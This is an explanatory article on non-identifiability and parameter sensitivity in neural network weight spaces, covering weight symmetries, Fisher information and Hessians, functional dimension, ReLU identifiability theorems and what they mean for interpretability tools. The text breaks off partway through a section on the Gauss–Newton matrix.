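# Non-identifiability and parameter sensitivity in neural network weight spaces

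## What do identifiability and parameter sensitivity mean for a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The weights are non-identifiable when some other setting of them gives exactly the same output for every input. Parameter sensitivity is how much the network's predictions change when the weights move a small distance in a given direction.

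Identifiability and parameter sensitivity are ideas from statistics, where they describe how much we can learn about a model's parameters from data. They also matter in interpretability, the study of how a trained network arrives at its outputs, because researchers there make claims about a network's internals, and networks with many different internals can produce the same outputs.

### From weights to predictions

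Write w for one complete setting of the weights, which is a single point in weight space. Once the architecture is fixed (how many layers, how many neurons, which connections), each w determines a function f(x, w) from inputs x to outputs. A further step turns this function into a probability distribution p(y | x, w) over possible answers y. A language model, for instance, computes a score for each possible next word and converts the scores into probabilities. For a network that outputs a single number, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, treat the output as the mean of a bell curve with variance 1:

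p(y | x, w) = (2π)^(−1/2) · exp(−½ (y − f(x, w))²)

Under this choice, the weights with the highest likelihood are also those with the smallest squared error. The distribution also determines the network's function, because the network's output is the distribution's mean. In a language model, the probabilities don't fully determine the function, because adding the same constant to every word's score changes the function but not the probabilities.

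### Identifiability and the fibre

A model is globally identifiable if the map from w to p(y | x, w) is one-to-one, so that two different weight settings never give the same predictions. Neural networks almost never meet this standard, because swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function unchanged.

A more useful definition ignores such relabellings. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, define the fibre of a weight setting as the set of all weight settings that compute the same function. They work with ReLU networks, whose neurons output their weighted input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Reordering the neurons in these networks leaves the function unchanged, as does multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing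 weights by the same number. They call a weight setting identifiable if these two operations generate its whole fibre. This is identifiability up to symmetry, and it always depends on which symmetries one ignores.

Local identifiability is a weaker condition. It requires only that no other point in some small neighbourhood of w gives the same predictions as w; points farther away in weight space may still do so.

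### Score, KL divergence, Fisher matrix and Hessian

Sensitivity needs a way to measure how far predictions have moved. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the predictions at w to the predictions at w′ is

D(w ‖ w′) = E[ log p(y | x, w) − log p(y | x, w′) ],

where E averages over inputs x from the data and answers y drawn from the predictions at w. It is zero when the two sets of predictions agree and positive otherwise. For the bell-curve model it reduces to half the average squared difference between the two outputs, ½ E[(f(x, w) − f(x, w′))²].

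The score is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the weights, s = ∇ log p(y | x, w). It is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the log-probability of an answer rises as that weight rises. The Fisher information matrix is the average of the score times its own transpose, I(w) = E[s sᵀ]. For the bell-curve model the noise averages out and leaves

I(w) = E[∇f ∇fᵀ],

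with ∇f the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The link to KL divergence is an expansion for small changes δ, which *A Differentiable Covariance Calculus for Linear Gaussian Bayesian Networks* (2026) gives in this form:

D(w ‖ w + δ) = ½ δᵀ I(w) δ + terms smaller than |δ|²

The eigenvectors of I(w) are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue measures how sensitive the predictions are to moving the weights along its eigenvector. If an eigenvector v has eigenvalue zero, then vᵀ I(w) v = E[(v·s)²] = 0. An average of squares is zero only if the squares are zero, so v·s is zero for essentially every input and answer. Since v·s is the first-order change in log-probability as the weights move along v, the predictions do not change to first order in that direction, though they may still change at second order or higher. If I(w) is invertible, no such direction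 exists and the model is locally identifiable at w, a standard result that *Observable Geometry of Singular Statistical Models* (2026) restates.

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, is a close relative that practitioners often use in the Fisher matrix's place. With loss L(w) = E[−log p(y | x, w)], now averaging over the true answers in the data, the bell-curve model gives

Hessian = E[∇f ∇fᵀ] − E[(y − f) ∇²f].

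The first term is the Fisher matrix. The second term is zero when f(x, w) equals the true average answer for every input. More generally, Watanabe (2012) notes in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* that the two matrices coincide at weights that reproduce the true distribution. At other weights they can differ greatly, as the example below shows.

### A network with two weights

The smallest network with interesting behaviour has one hidden neuron and two weights:

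f(x) = a·tanh(bx)

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and passes through zero. The answer y is f(x) plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. Gietelink Oldenziel (2021) uses this network with the same notation in *Singular Information Geometry*, and Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006) analyse it with several inputs in *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds*.

Its gradient is ∇f = (tanh(bx), a·x·sech²(bx)), where sech² is the derivative of tanh. The Fisher matrix follows by averaging over inputs:

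- top left: E[tanh²(bx)]
- bottom right: a²·E[x²·sech⁴(bx)]
- both off-diagonal entries: a·E[x·tanh(bx)·sech²(bx)]

Its rank (the number of non-zero eigenvalues) depends on where in the plane the weights sit.

| Weights | Gradient of f | Rank of the Fisher matrix | Directions with no first-order effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | (tanh x, x·sech² x) | 2 | none |
| a = 0, b = 1 | (tanh x, 0) | 1 | changing b |
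| a = 1, b = 0 | (0, x) | 1 | changing a |
| a = 0, b = 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | all |

The rank at a = b = 1 is 2 because tanh x and x·sech² x are not multiples of one another. Their ratio, sinh(2x)/(2x), varies with x. The rank also depends on the input distribution. If every input were x = 1, the matrix would be built from a single gradient vector, and its rank could not exceed 1 for any a and b.

The slope of f at x = 0 is ab, and for large inputs the size of the output levels off at |a|. The fibre containing a = b = 1 therefore has only two points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Flipping both signs leaves the function unchanged because tanh(−bx) = −tanh(bx). By the same argument, every fibre where ab is not zero has two points. The fibre of the zero function is the set of all points with ab = 0, which is both axes. Amari and colleagues call it the critical set. If we treat all weight settings that compute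 the same function as a single point, both axes become one point, which joins two otherwise separate families of functions, the rising and the falling ones.

Near the origin, where a and b are small, the output is roughly abx, so the KL divergence from the zero function is about ½a²b²·E[x²]. Moving from the origin along either axis leaves the function unchanged. Moving diagonally changes it, but the divergence grows more slowly than quadratically. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, write that a non-invertible Fisher matrix implies directions in which the output would not change. Strictly, that holds only to first order, since moving diagonally from the origin does change the output. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, an online introduction to Watanabe's theory, makes the related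 point that taking the rank of the Fisher matrix as the number of effective parameters would give zero at a crossing like this one, although the function can vary nearby.

The Fisher matrix and the Hessian also differ at the origin. Suppose the data come from the network with a = b = 1, and x is 1 or 2 with equal probability. At a = b = 0, the Fisher matrix is zero, but the Hessian has diagonal entries of zero and off-diagonal entries of −E[xy] ≈ −1.34, so its eigenvalues are about ±1.34. The loss therefore has a saddle at the origin, which we couldn't tell from the Fisher matrix alone, and gradient-based training can eventually leave it.

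### Exact symmetry, singular degeneracy and weak sensitivity

People use "non-identifiable", "degenerate" and "flat" for several different situations. The two-weight network contains an example of each.

An **exact symmetry** is a change of weights that leaves the network's function unchanged wherever in weight space it is applied. The sign flip from (a, b) to (−a, −b) is one example. It only relabels the neuron, and the Fisher matrix is invertible at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1). *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues, 2026) considers larger networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons and biases. It shows that if no neuron is redundant, sign flips and reorderings of the neurons are the only weight changes that preserve the function. Other symmetries are continuous, and these make the Fisher matrix singular. For example, rescaling a ReLU neuron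 traces out a curve of weight settings with identical predictions, and the direction along that curve has eigenvalue zero. Accordingly, Murfet and colleagues find that the Fisher matrix of a feedforward ReLU network is degenerate at every non-trivial weight setting. A zero eigenvalue may therefore reflect only a choice of scale.

**Singular degeneracy** is a loss of rank at special weight settings, beyond the loss caused by symmetries that hold everywhere. In the example, it happens on the two axes. When a = 0, the neuron has no effect on the output, so b can take any value. This freedom exists only when a = 0, since the same change of b at a = 1 gives a different function. Relabelling neurons or fixing a scale does not remove it. At such points, the KL divergence may lack the good quadratic approximation that the classical large-sample theorems of statistics rely on.

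With **weak sensitivity**, the Fisher matrix is invertible, but some changes to the weights barely affect the output. For example, at a = 0.01 and b = 1, with x again 1 or 2 at equal odds, the weights are identifiable up to the sign flip. Yet doubling b to 2 shifts the output by only about 0.002 at x = 1 and by less at x = 2, for a KL divergence of about one millionth. It would take roughly a million observations to separate the two values of b by one unit of log-likelihood. With a = 0, no number of observations could separate them. Even at a = b = 1, well away from both axes, the eigenvalues are about 0.83 and 0.027, so a small step in the stiffer direction produces about 31 times as much KL divergence as an equal step in the softer one.

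Modellers in biology call the weak case a failure of practical identifiability, and whether a weight fails depends on the amount of data and the error one tolerates. *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025) applies the idea to a small network fitted to a sine curve. Its method sorts the neurons by whether the data constrain their weights, then keeps the unconstrained neurons fixed for the rest of training. This is sensible for a nearly flat direction, but it does not show that the direction is exactly flat, because a tiny eigenvalue and a zero one can be hard to tell apart on a computer.

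Watanabe calls a model regular if the map from parameters to distributions is one-to-one and the Fisher matrix is always positive definite (all eigenvalues above zero), and singular otherwise. "Singular" therefore covers two failures, and either can occur without the other. The sign flip breaks the one-to-one condition at (1, 1), but the Fisher matrix there is still invertible. The one-weight model f(x) = w³x gives a different function for every w, but its gradient 3w²x vanishes at w = 0, and so does the Fisher matrix. *The Cramér-Rao inequality on singular statistical models I* (2017) distinguishes unidentifiable points from singular points and warns that usage varies. *DSLT 1* treats non-identifiability as the easy part and the degenerate Fisher matrix as what really changes the statistics. With continuous symmetries, both failures occur together, which is probably why writers so often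 conflate them.

### What the looseness might mean for interpretability

Probes, circuits and ablations are three interpretability tools that recur in this debate. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict some property of the input from a network's activations, the numbers its neurons output for that input. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that a researcher claims carries out a particular computation. In an ablation, a researcher removes or replaces a component's output to see how the network's predictions change.

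In the two-weight network, a probe's result can depend on the choice of weights even when the function stays the same. With a = 0 and b = 1, the hidden neuron outputs tanh x, and a probe can tell x = 1 from x = 2 without error. With a = 1 and b = 0, the neuron outputs zero for every input, so the same probe cannot tell them apart. Both networks lie on the fibre of the zero function, and ablating the neuron changes neither network's predictions. The sign flip has a smaller effect, because it reverses the sign of the probe's coefficient but leaves its accuracy unchanged.

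*Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* (2024) argues from this sort of freedom that, because a parameter's role in a singular model is not uniquely determined, checking the parameters cannot establish whether the model has learned what its designer intended. As stated, that conclusion is too broad. An interpretability researcher can read the weights directly instead of inferring them from the function, and a claim about how one particular network works can be true even if another network computes the same function differently.

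Networks can perform the same task by different mechanisms. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports on 30 small recurrent networks that all track the parity of a binary sequence with 100% accuracy. By the study's criterion, the smallest set of hidden units that carried the task variable had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Networks with equal accuracy can still compute different functions, so these networks need not share a fibre. A single network can also have more than one explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes an exhaustive search of small networks trained on Boolean functions, which found multiple circuits with zero error and more than one valid interpretation of a single circuit. The weights were fixed during the search, so freedom in the weights cannot be the direct cause of these multiple explanations.

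Some changes to a network's weights have little or no effect on its output. Whether this undermines claims about what the network computes may well depend on whether the change comes from a symmetry that reorders neurons, a degeneracy that leaves a neuron unused, or a direction in weight space that matters very little.

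## Which different weights compute the same function?

Most exact symmetries of a neural network come from one piece of algebra. Let a hidden layer compute h = φ(Wx + b). Here W holds the incoming weights, b holds the biases, and φ is the activation function, such as tanh or ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately. The next layer receives Vh + c. Now suppose an invertible matrix M passes through the activation function, meaning that φ(Mz) = Mφ(z) for every z. If we replace W with MW, b with Mb and V with VM⁻¹, the next layer receives the same numbers as before:

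VM⁻¹ φ(MWx + Mb) = VM⁻¹M φ(Wx + b) = V φ(Wx + b)

Which matrices qualify depends on φ. Permutation matrices, which reorder the neurons, always qualify. A tanh layer also allows diagonal matrices of +1s and −1s, which give the sign flips seen in the two-weight network. A layer of ten tanh neurons therefore has 10! × 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent weight settings. The logistic sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) also allows sign flips, but because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), each flip requires a correction to the next layer's bias.

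ReLU, written [z]₊, satisfies [λz]₊ = λ[z]₊ for every positive λ, so M can be any diagonal matrix with positive entries. This gives the rescaling described earlier, and each hidden neuron adds one free dimension to the fibre. Rescaling changes the curvature of the loss, although the function stays the same.

### Attention heads

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, move information between words through attention heads. If x_i and x_j are the activation vectors at two words, a head computes a query W_Q x_i and a key W_K x_j. Their dot product determines how much weight word i gives to word j. The head then averages the value vectors W_V x_j with these weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O. No activation function stands between W_Q and W_K, or between W_V and W_O, so any invertible matrices A and B leave the head's behaviour unchanged:

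- query–key: W_Qᵀ W_K = (AᵀW_Q)ᵀ (A⁻¹W_K)
- value–output: W_O W_V = (W_O B⁻¹)(B W_V)

In a head of width 64, A and B each have 64 × 64 = 4,096 free entries, so together they give the head 8,192 free dimensions. The smallest GPT-2 model has 144 such heads, for a total of about 1.18 million free dimensions, or roughly 1% of its weights. A coordinate of a query vector depends on an arbitrary choice of basis, while the product W_QᵀW_K does not.

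Rotary position encoding removes most of the query–key freedom. It splits the 64 coordinates of each query and key into 32 pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the word's position, at a different speed for each pair. The dot product becomes qᵀR_s k, where R_s is the rotation for two words s positions apart. A change of basis A now preserves this product only if A R_s A⁻¹ = R_s for every s. Because the speeds differ, A cannot mix the pairs, and within a pair it can only rotate and rescale. That leaves two dimensions for each of the 32 pairs, or 64 in all. The model does not rotate the values, so the value–output freedom stays at 4,096 dimensions.

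| Part of the network | Changes that preserve the function | Free dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 64 tanh neurons | reordering, sign flips | 0 |
| 64 ReLU neurons | reordering, positive rescaling | 64 |
| Query–key, width 64 | any invertible change of basis | 4,096 |
| Query–key with rotary encoding | rotation and rescaling within each pair | 64 |
| Value–output, width 64 | any invertible change of basis | 4,096 |

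### Uniqueness for tanh and sigmoid networks

Every weight setting has these symmetries. It's harder to show that there are no others. Sussmann (1992), in *Uniqueness of the weights for minimal feedforward nets with a given input-output map*, did so for tanh networks with one hidden layer. His theorem requires the network to be irreducible, which means that:

- no neuron has a zero outgoing weight
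- no neuron has incoming weights that are all zero
- no two neurons have the same incoming weights and bias, up to a common change of sign

If any of these conditions fails, the network has a redundant neuron, which contributes nothing, contributes only a constant, or duplicates another neuron. In the network a·tanh(bx), the conditions fail exactly on the two axes, where a = 0 or b = 0. Sussmann also proved that an irreducible network computes its function with the fewest possible neurons.

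*Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (Fefferman, 1994) extended uniqueness to tanh networks of any depth, under stricter conditions. No weight or bias may be zero, no two biases in a layer may have the same absolute value, and the ratio of two weights leaving the same neuron may not be a fraction with a small denominator. Almost all weight settings satisfy these conditions. The proof extends the inputs to complex numbers, where tanh becomes infinite at certain imaginary values. Each layer then produces its own singularities, and those of later layers accumulate around those of earlier ones. Fefferman uses this pattern to recover the number of layers, then their widths and weights. *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) mentions a similar theorem for a slightly wider class of sigmoid-shaped activation functions.

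### Reading a ReLU network's weights from its kinks

A ReLU network is linear in patches, with kinks where the patches meet. With one hidden layer, the function is

f(x) = Σ vᵢ [wᵢ·x + bᵢ]₊ + c,

and neuron i produces a kink along the line or plane wᵢ·x + bᵢ = 0. The position of the kink gives wᵢ and bᵢ up to a common factor. The gradient of f changes by vᵢwᵢ across the kink, which gives the outgoing weight once we fix the neuron's scale.

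We still need to know on which side of the kink the neuron is active. Since [−z]₊ = [z]₊ − z, a neuron facing the other way produces the same kink and changes the function only by a linear term. That term usually gives the direction away, but several such terms can cancel:

[x]₊ − [x − 1]₊ = 1 + [−x]₊ − [1 − x]₊

Both sides are zero for negative x, rise to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, and stay there. The neurons on the left-hand side are active for large x, and those on the right-hand side for small x. Reordering and positive rescaling cannot turn one network into the other, so this is a hidden symmetry.

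A deeper network's function gives more information about its weights. A second-layer neuron also has a boundary where it switches on, but that boundary bends wherever it crosses a first-layer neuron's boundary, because the first-layer neuron starts or stops contributing there. *Reverse-engineering deep ReLU networks* (Rolnick and Kording, 2020) uses these crossings to reconstruct weights. The boundary that runs straight through a crossing belongs to the earlier layer, and the size of the bend in the other boundary gives the weight between the two neurons. The method works only if every neuron's boundary crosses the boundary of every neuron in the next layer and the crossings are visible as kinks in the network's output.

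Hidden symmetries appear when parts of this geometry are missing. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) describes several ways this can happen. A neuron beyond the first layer may never switch on, so small changes to its incoming weights have no effect. Two neurons in adjacent layers may never be active together, which makes the weight between them irrelevant. A later neuron may output zero over a whole region, erasing whatever the earlier layers computed there. A layer's activations may all lie in a flat subspace, so a neuron in the next layer can tilt its boundary around that subspace without changing its output.

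Gegenfurtner and colleagues found another kind of hidden symmetry, which comes from the way two layers combine. A small case of it is

g(x₁, x₂) = [ [x₁]₊ − [x₂]₊ − 1 ]₊

The outer neuron is active only when x₁ is greater than 1. The first inner neuron switches on at x₁ = 0, but nothing in the output depends on that threshold. We can move it and correct the outer bias, which gives [ [x₁ + 0.5]₊ − [x₂]₊ − 1.5 ]₊, the same function. A less obvious rewriting is

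g(x₁, x₂) = [ [x₁ − x₂]₊ − [−x₂]₊ − 1 ]₊

The inner neurons respond to x₁ and x₂ in the first version and to x₁ − x₂ and −x₂ in this one, but both versions give the same output for every input. In general, the threshold can move when every second-layer neuron has a negative bias, a positive weight from one particular first-layer neuron, and negative weights from all the others. The rewriting that changes what the inner neurons respond to also requires the second hidden layer to have only one neuron.

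### Functional dimension

The functional dimension at a weight setting is the number of independent directions in which small weight changes can alter the function. It equals the largest rank, over all finite sets of inputs, of the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. For the single-output bell-curve model, it is also the largest rank the Fisher matrix can have at those weights under any input distribution.

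Grigsby and colleagues illustrate in their 2022 paper how much it can vary within one architecture. Their example has seven parameters and a ReLU on the output:

[ e[ax + b]₊ + f[cx + d]₊ + g ]₊

Suppose d is negative and the other six are positive. The function has two kinks, two non-zero slopes and a starting height. These five numbers are independent, so the functional dimension is 5, and the two missing dimensions come from rescaling the two hidden neurons. Now suppose c and f are positive and the other five are negative. The output is zero up to a single kink and then rises at slope fc. The kink's position and the slope determine this function, so the functional dimension is 2 and the fibre has five dimensions. The first hidden neuron is active for some inputs, but its outgoing weight is negative, and the output neuron stays at zero there.

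If a network has full functional dimension, the rescalings account for all of the continuous freedom in its weights, but isolated alternative weights may still compute the same function. For example, the network [x]₊ − [x − 1]₊ has full functional dimension and also has the hidden symmetry shown earlier.

### Which ReLU architectures have identifiable weights?

Because hidden symmetries exist, a given ReLU architecture may not have any identifiable weights. In *Functional vs. parametric equivalence of ReLU networks*, Phuong and Lampert (2020) found an open set of identifiable weights in architectures whose layers never get wider from input to output. An open set contains a small ball around each of its points, so it has positive volume. Grigsby and colleagues' 2023 paper covers architectures in which no hidden layer is narrower than the input. Neither result covers networks that first widen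 and then become narrower than the input.

Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, close this gap by proving that an open set of identifiable weights exists whenever the input and all hidden layers have width at least two. Their theorem is also stronger because it shows that these weights are unique among all settings. Rolnick and Kording's reconstruction shows uniqueness only among settings that meet the same geometric conditions, and Phuong and Lampert show it only among generic settings, which avoid certain exact coincidences and make up almost all of weight space.

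They also question the 2023 proof. Its construction makes the boundaries of adjacent layers cross, but a later layer may be inactive near a crossing, leaving no kink in the output there. They illustrate the problem with an architecture of four layers of width two.

Their own construction avoids it by working inside a bounded region of input space, one layer at a time. The boundaries of each layer are nearly parallel sheets that do not meet within the region, and the boundaries of the next layer cut across all of them. For every input in the region, at least one neuron in each layer is active, so no crossing disappears from the output. Small changes to the weights preserve these properties, so the construction gives an open set. The last step removes functions that some non-generic setting also computes. These functions form a set of lower dimension, and an open set of weights remains.

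The theorem also settles the functional dimension of these architectures, meaning the largest value over all weight settings. It equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. For layer widths n₀, n₁, …, n_{L+1}, from input to output, it is

n₀n₁ + n₁n₂ + … + n_L n_{L+1} + n_{L+1}

The architecture (2,3,2,1) has two inputs, hidden layers of three and two neurons, and one output. Counting weights and biases, its layers have 3 × 3 = 9, 2 × 4 = 8 and 1 × 3 = 3 parameters, or 20 in total. Subtracting one for each of the 5 hidden neurons gives a functional dimension of 15, which matches the formula (6 + 6 + 2 + 1 = 15). Phuong and Lampert's theorem does not cover this architecture, because it widens from two inputs to three neurons in the first hidden layer.

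The width condition matters to the proof because everything after a one-neuron layer depends on a single number, so the boundaries of later layers cannot cross. Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some architectures with such a layer have no identifiable weights.

### How common are identifiable weights?

The word "most" in Grillo and Montúfar's title refers to architectures, not weights. Even when an architecture has an open set of identifiable weights, that set can be a small part of weight space.

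The architecture (2,3,2,1) shows this. Each neuron in its second hidden layer has three incoming weights and a bias. The first layer's outputs are never negative, so if all four are negative, the neuron never switches on, and small changes to its incoming weights don't affect the output. If all four are positive, the neuron is always on, and we can raise its bias slightly and lower the output bias to match. The weights are not identifiable in either case. If all signs are equally likely, a given neuron falls into one of these cases with probability 2/16. The chance that at least one of the two neurons does so is 1 − (14/16)², so at least 23% of the weight settings in this architecture are not identifiable, even though it satisfies the theorem.

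Gegenfurtner and colleagues give an exact test for networks with two hidden layers whose first hidden layer is no wider than the input. A generic weight setting is non-identifiable exactly when some second-layer neuron has all-negative incoming weights and bias, some second-layer neuron has all-positive ones, or the second layer has the sign pattern that lets a first-layer threshold move. Because the test depends only on signs, we can find the identifiable share of weight space by counting sign patterns. For the architecture (2,2,2,1), the second layer has six weights and biases, which give 64 sign patterns. The test is passed by 34 of them, so about 53% of weight space is identifiable. The share rises quickly with width, and their lower bound for the architecture (10,10,10,1) is 99%.

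Greater depth seems to reduce the share. Grigsby and colleagues' 2023 paper reports the functional dimension of 5,000 randomly initialised networks for each of several architectures, with inputs as wide as the hidden layers:

| Width | Full functional dimension, three hidden layers | Full functional dimension, five hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

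When Grigsby and colleagues kept the input at width 5 and widened only the hidden layers, the share fell slightly. They computed ranks from a finite sample of inputs, which can miss a weight that affects the output only in a small region of input space, so the true shares may be higher. That might explain part of the gap between 48% here and 99% for two hidden layers of the same width. The networks were untrained, and training may well change how many neurons are always off or always on.

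### Non-identifiable networks with no neuron to spare

In Sussmann's theorem, extra freedom in the weights comes from redundant neurons, but ReLU networks can have extra freedom even when no neuron is redundant. Grillo and Montúfar describe an open set of weights that are not identifiable, even though no neuron can be removed from the corresponding networks without changing the function. Their theorem requires at least two hidden layers, at least two neurons in every layer (including the output), and at least four in the last hidden layer.

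If two neurons in the last hidden layer have positive incoming weights and biases, both are always on. Together they contribute the linear map VW, where W holds their incoming weights and biases and V their outgoing weights. Replacing W with MW and V with VM⁻¹ leaves this map unchanged, and both neurons stay on if the 2 × 2 matrix M is close enough to the identity. The pair therefore has the same freedom of basis as an attention head, at least for small changes. M has four free entries, and rescaling the two neurons accounts for two of them, which leaves two new dimensions. But for typical weights, one always-on neuron can't replace the pair, because VW has rank two and a single neuron can contribute only a rank-one map.

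Grillo and Montúfar's count of two dimensions looks too low. A change in the output bias can also offset a change in either neuron's bias, as in the (2,3,2,1) example, which adds two more. Gegenfurtner and colleagues' formula for always-on neurons also gives four. This affects the proof that every neuron is necessary, which compares the dimension of this family with that of smaller networks. With four extra dimensions, the comparison no longer works as written, though the conclusion still seems right given the rank argument.

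Polynomial networks, whose activation function raises its input to a fixed power, behave more uniformly than ReLU networks. According to Grillo and Montúfar's summary of recent work by Shahverdi, Usevich, Finkel and their colleagues, almost all weights in polynomial networks are identifiable up to reordering and rescaling if the power is high enough. If one generic weight setting is identifiable, all generic settings are. A polynomial that is non-zero somewhere is non-zero almost everywhere, so a drop in rank happens either at every weight setting or only on a set of zero volume. A ReLU network follows a different polynomial formula for each pattern of active neurons, and the rank can differ between patterns.

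Depth is also easier to handle in polynomial networks, where checking pairs of adjacent layers can be enough to establish identifiability. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct three ReLU layers for which this check fails, because each adjacent pair is identifiable but the three layers together are not.

### What the theorems assume

The uniqueness theorems all assume that we know the function exactly at every input in its domain, but in practice we know its values at only finitely many inputs. With N examples and one output, at most N independent directions in weight space can change the outputs on those examples to first order, a bound that follows from Grigsby and colleagues' definition. If a network has a million weights and we have 10,000 examples, at least 990,000 independent directions leave those outputs unchanged to first order. Grillo and Montúfar list identifiability from finite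 data as an open problem.

Knowing the function approximately at every input would not be enough to recover the weights approximately either. *Topological Properties of the Set of Functions Generated by Neural Networks of Fixed Size* (Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender, 2021) proved that the map from weights to functions is not inverse stable for any activation function in practical use. Two networks can compute nearly equal functions even when no weights that produce one function are close to any weights that produce the other.

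A small change to the earlier hidden symmetry gives an example. On the interval from −1 to 2, consider

f₁(x) = [x]₊ − 0.999[x − 1]₊
f₂(x) = 1 + 0.999[−x]₊ − [1 − x]₊

These functions never differ by more than 0.001. Each has identifiable weights in a network with two hidden neurons, because the linear terms no longer cancel exactly. Every such network for f₁ has an output bias of 0 and neurons that are active to the right of their kinks, while those for f₂ have an output bias of 1 and neurons that are active to the left. Because the output biases differ by 1, any weights for f₁ are at least a distance of 1 from any weights for f₂. Replacing 0.999 with a number closer to 1 brings the functions as close together as we like, but the weights remain at least 1 apart.

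## What does the Fisher information say about which weights matter?

A fibre groups weight settings that compute the same function, so fibres alone cannot rank weights by importance. The Fisher matrix can rank them, at least locally, because its eigenvalues measure how quickly the predictions change along different directions in weight space. So far we have used its formula for networks with a single output, but a language model has thousands of outputs and needs a more general formula.

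### Building the matrix from the outputs

Suppose a network has m outputs, collected in a vector z. In a classifier or a language model, these are the scores that a final step converts into probabilities. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, with m rows and one column per weight. Let u be the gradient of log p(y | z) with respect to the outputs. By the chain rule, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the weights is Jᵀu. Since J depends on the input but not on the answer y, we can average over answers first:

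I(w) = E[Jᵀ u uᵀ J] = E[Jᵀ Σ J], where Σ = E[u uᵀ] for a given input

The last average is over inputs only. Σ is the Fisher matrix of the output distribution and measures how sensitive the probabilities are to the outputs, while J measures how sensitive the outputs are to the weights. Martens (2014) gives this derivation in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* and credits it to earlier work by Park, Amari and Fukumizu.

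For the bell-curve model, Σ is 1 and the formula becomes E[∇f ∇fᵀ]. Classifiers and language models usually use the softmax function, which sets the probability of answer k to p_k = exp(z_k) divided by the sum of all the exponentials. This gives Σ = diag(p) − p pᵀ. With two answers of probability p and 1 − p, the Fisher information weights a small change in the gap between their scores by p(1 − p). This weight is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the same change counts about 25 times as much when the two answers are equally likely.

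Adding the same constant to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so Σ gives zero in that direction. Sun and Nielsen (2019) show in *A Geometric Modeling of Occam's Razor in Deep Learning* that a direction in weight space has zero Fisher information exactly when a small step along it changes all the scores by the same amount, for essentially every input.

Averaging over inputs also affects which weights look important. Suppose a component strongly changes the outputs on one input in 10,000 and has no effect on the others. The Fisher matrix averages squared effects, so this component has the same Fisher value as one with a hundredth of the effect on every input. A small eigenvalue can therefore correspond to a component that strongly changes the outputs on rare inputs.

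### The Fisher matrix as a distance

The Fisher matrix defines a length √(δᵀ I(w) δ) for every small weight change δ. Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, describe this length as a distance measured in standard deviations of the predicted data. With N observations, the expected difference in log-likelihood is about ½N times the squared length. A change of length 0.1 therefore takes about 200 observations to produce an expected difference of 1, and one of length 0.01 takes about 20,000.

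A rule that assigns lengths to small steps in this way is a Riemannian metric if every non-zero step has positive length. In a network with degenerate directions, some steps have length zero, so the Fisher matrix is only a degenerate metric. For example, a path along a ReLU rescaling has length zero however far the weights move.

A good reason to measure differences between predictions with the Fisher metric is that the distance never increases when we merge two possible answers into one category. Merging discards information, so it should not make two sets of predictions easier to tell apart. Ordinary squared distance, however, can increase. Suppose three answers have probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and we change them by +0.01, +0.01 and −0.02. The squared distance is 0.0006. If we merge the first two answers, the changes become +0.02 and −0.02, and the squared distance rises to 0.0008.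 The Fisher metric divides each squared change by its probability before adding them up, which gives 0.00167 both before and after merging.

Nikolai Chentsov proved that this property singles out the Fisher metric. *Extending the Fisher metric to density matrices* states his theorem that Fisher information gives the only family of Riemannian metrics on finite probability distributions, up to a constant factor, that never increases when we merge or randomly reshuffle outcomes. An equivalent condition is that the metric stays the same when we replace the data with a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps all the information about the parameters. Dowty (2017), in *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families*, proves a version for exponential families, a class of distributions that includes the bell curve.

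Chentsov's theorem is about probability distributions. It justifies the choice of Σ but doesn't determine which inputs we should average over, and averaging over different inputs can completely change the ranking of the weights.

### Gauss–Newton and the Hessian

Researchers in optimisation arrive at nearly the same matrix by simplifying the Hessian. The two-part formula given earlier for the bell-curve model extends to any loss L that depends on the weights through the outputs:

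Hessian = E[Jᵀ H J] + E[sum over outputs k of (∂L/∂z_k) ∇²z_k]

The first part, E[JᵀHJ], is the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, taken at the true answer. This matrix keeps the curvature of the loss but treats the outputs as linear in the weights.

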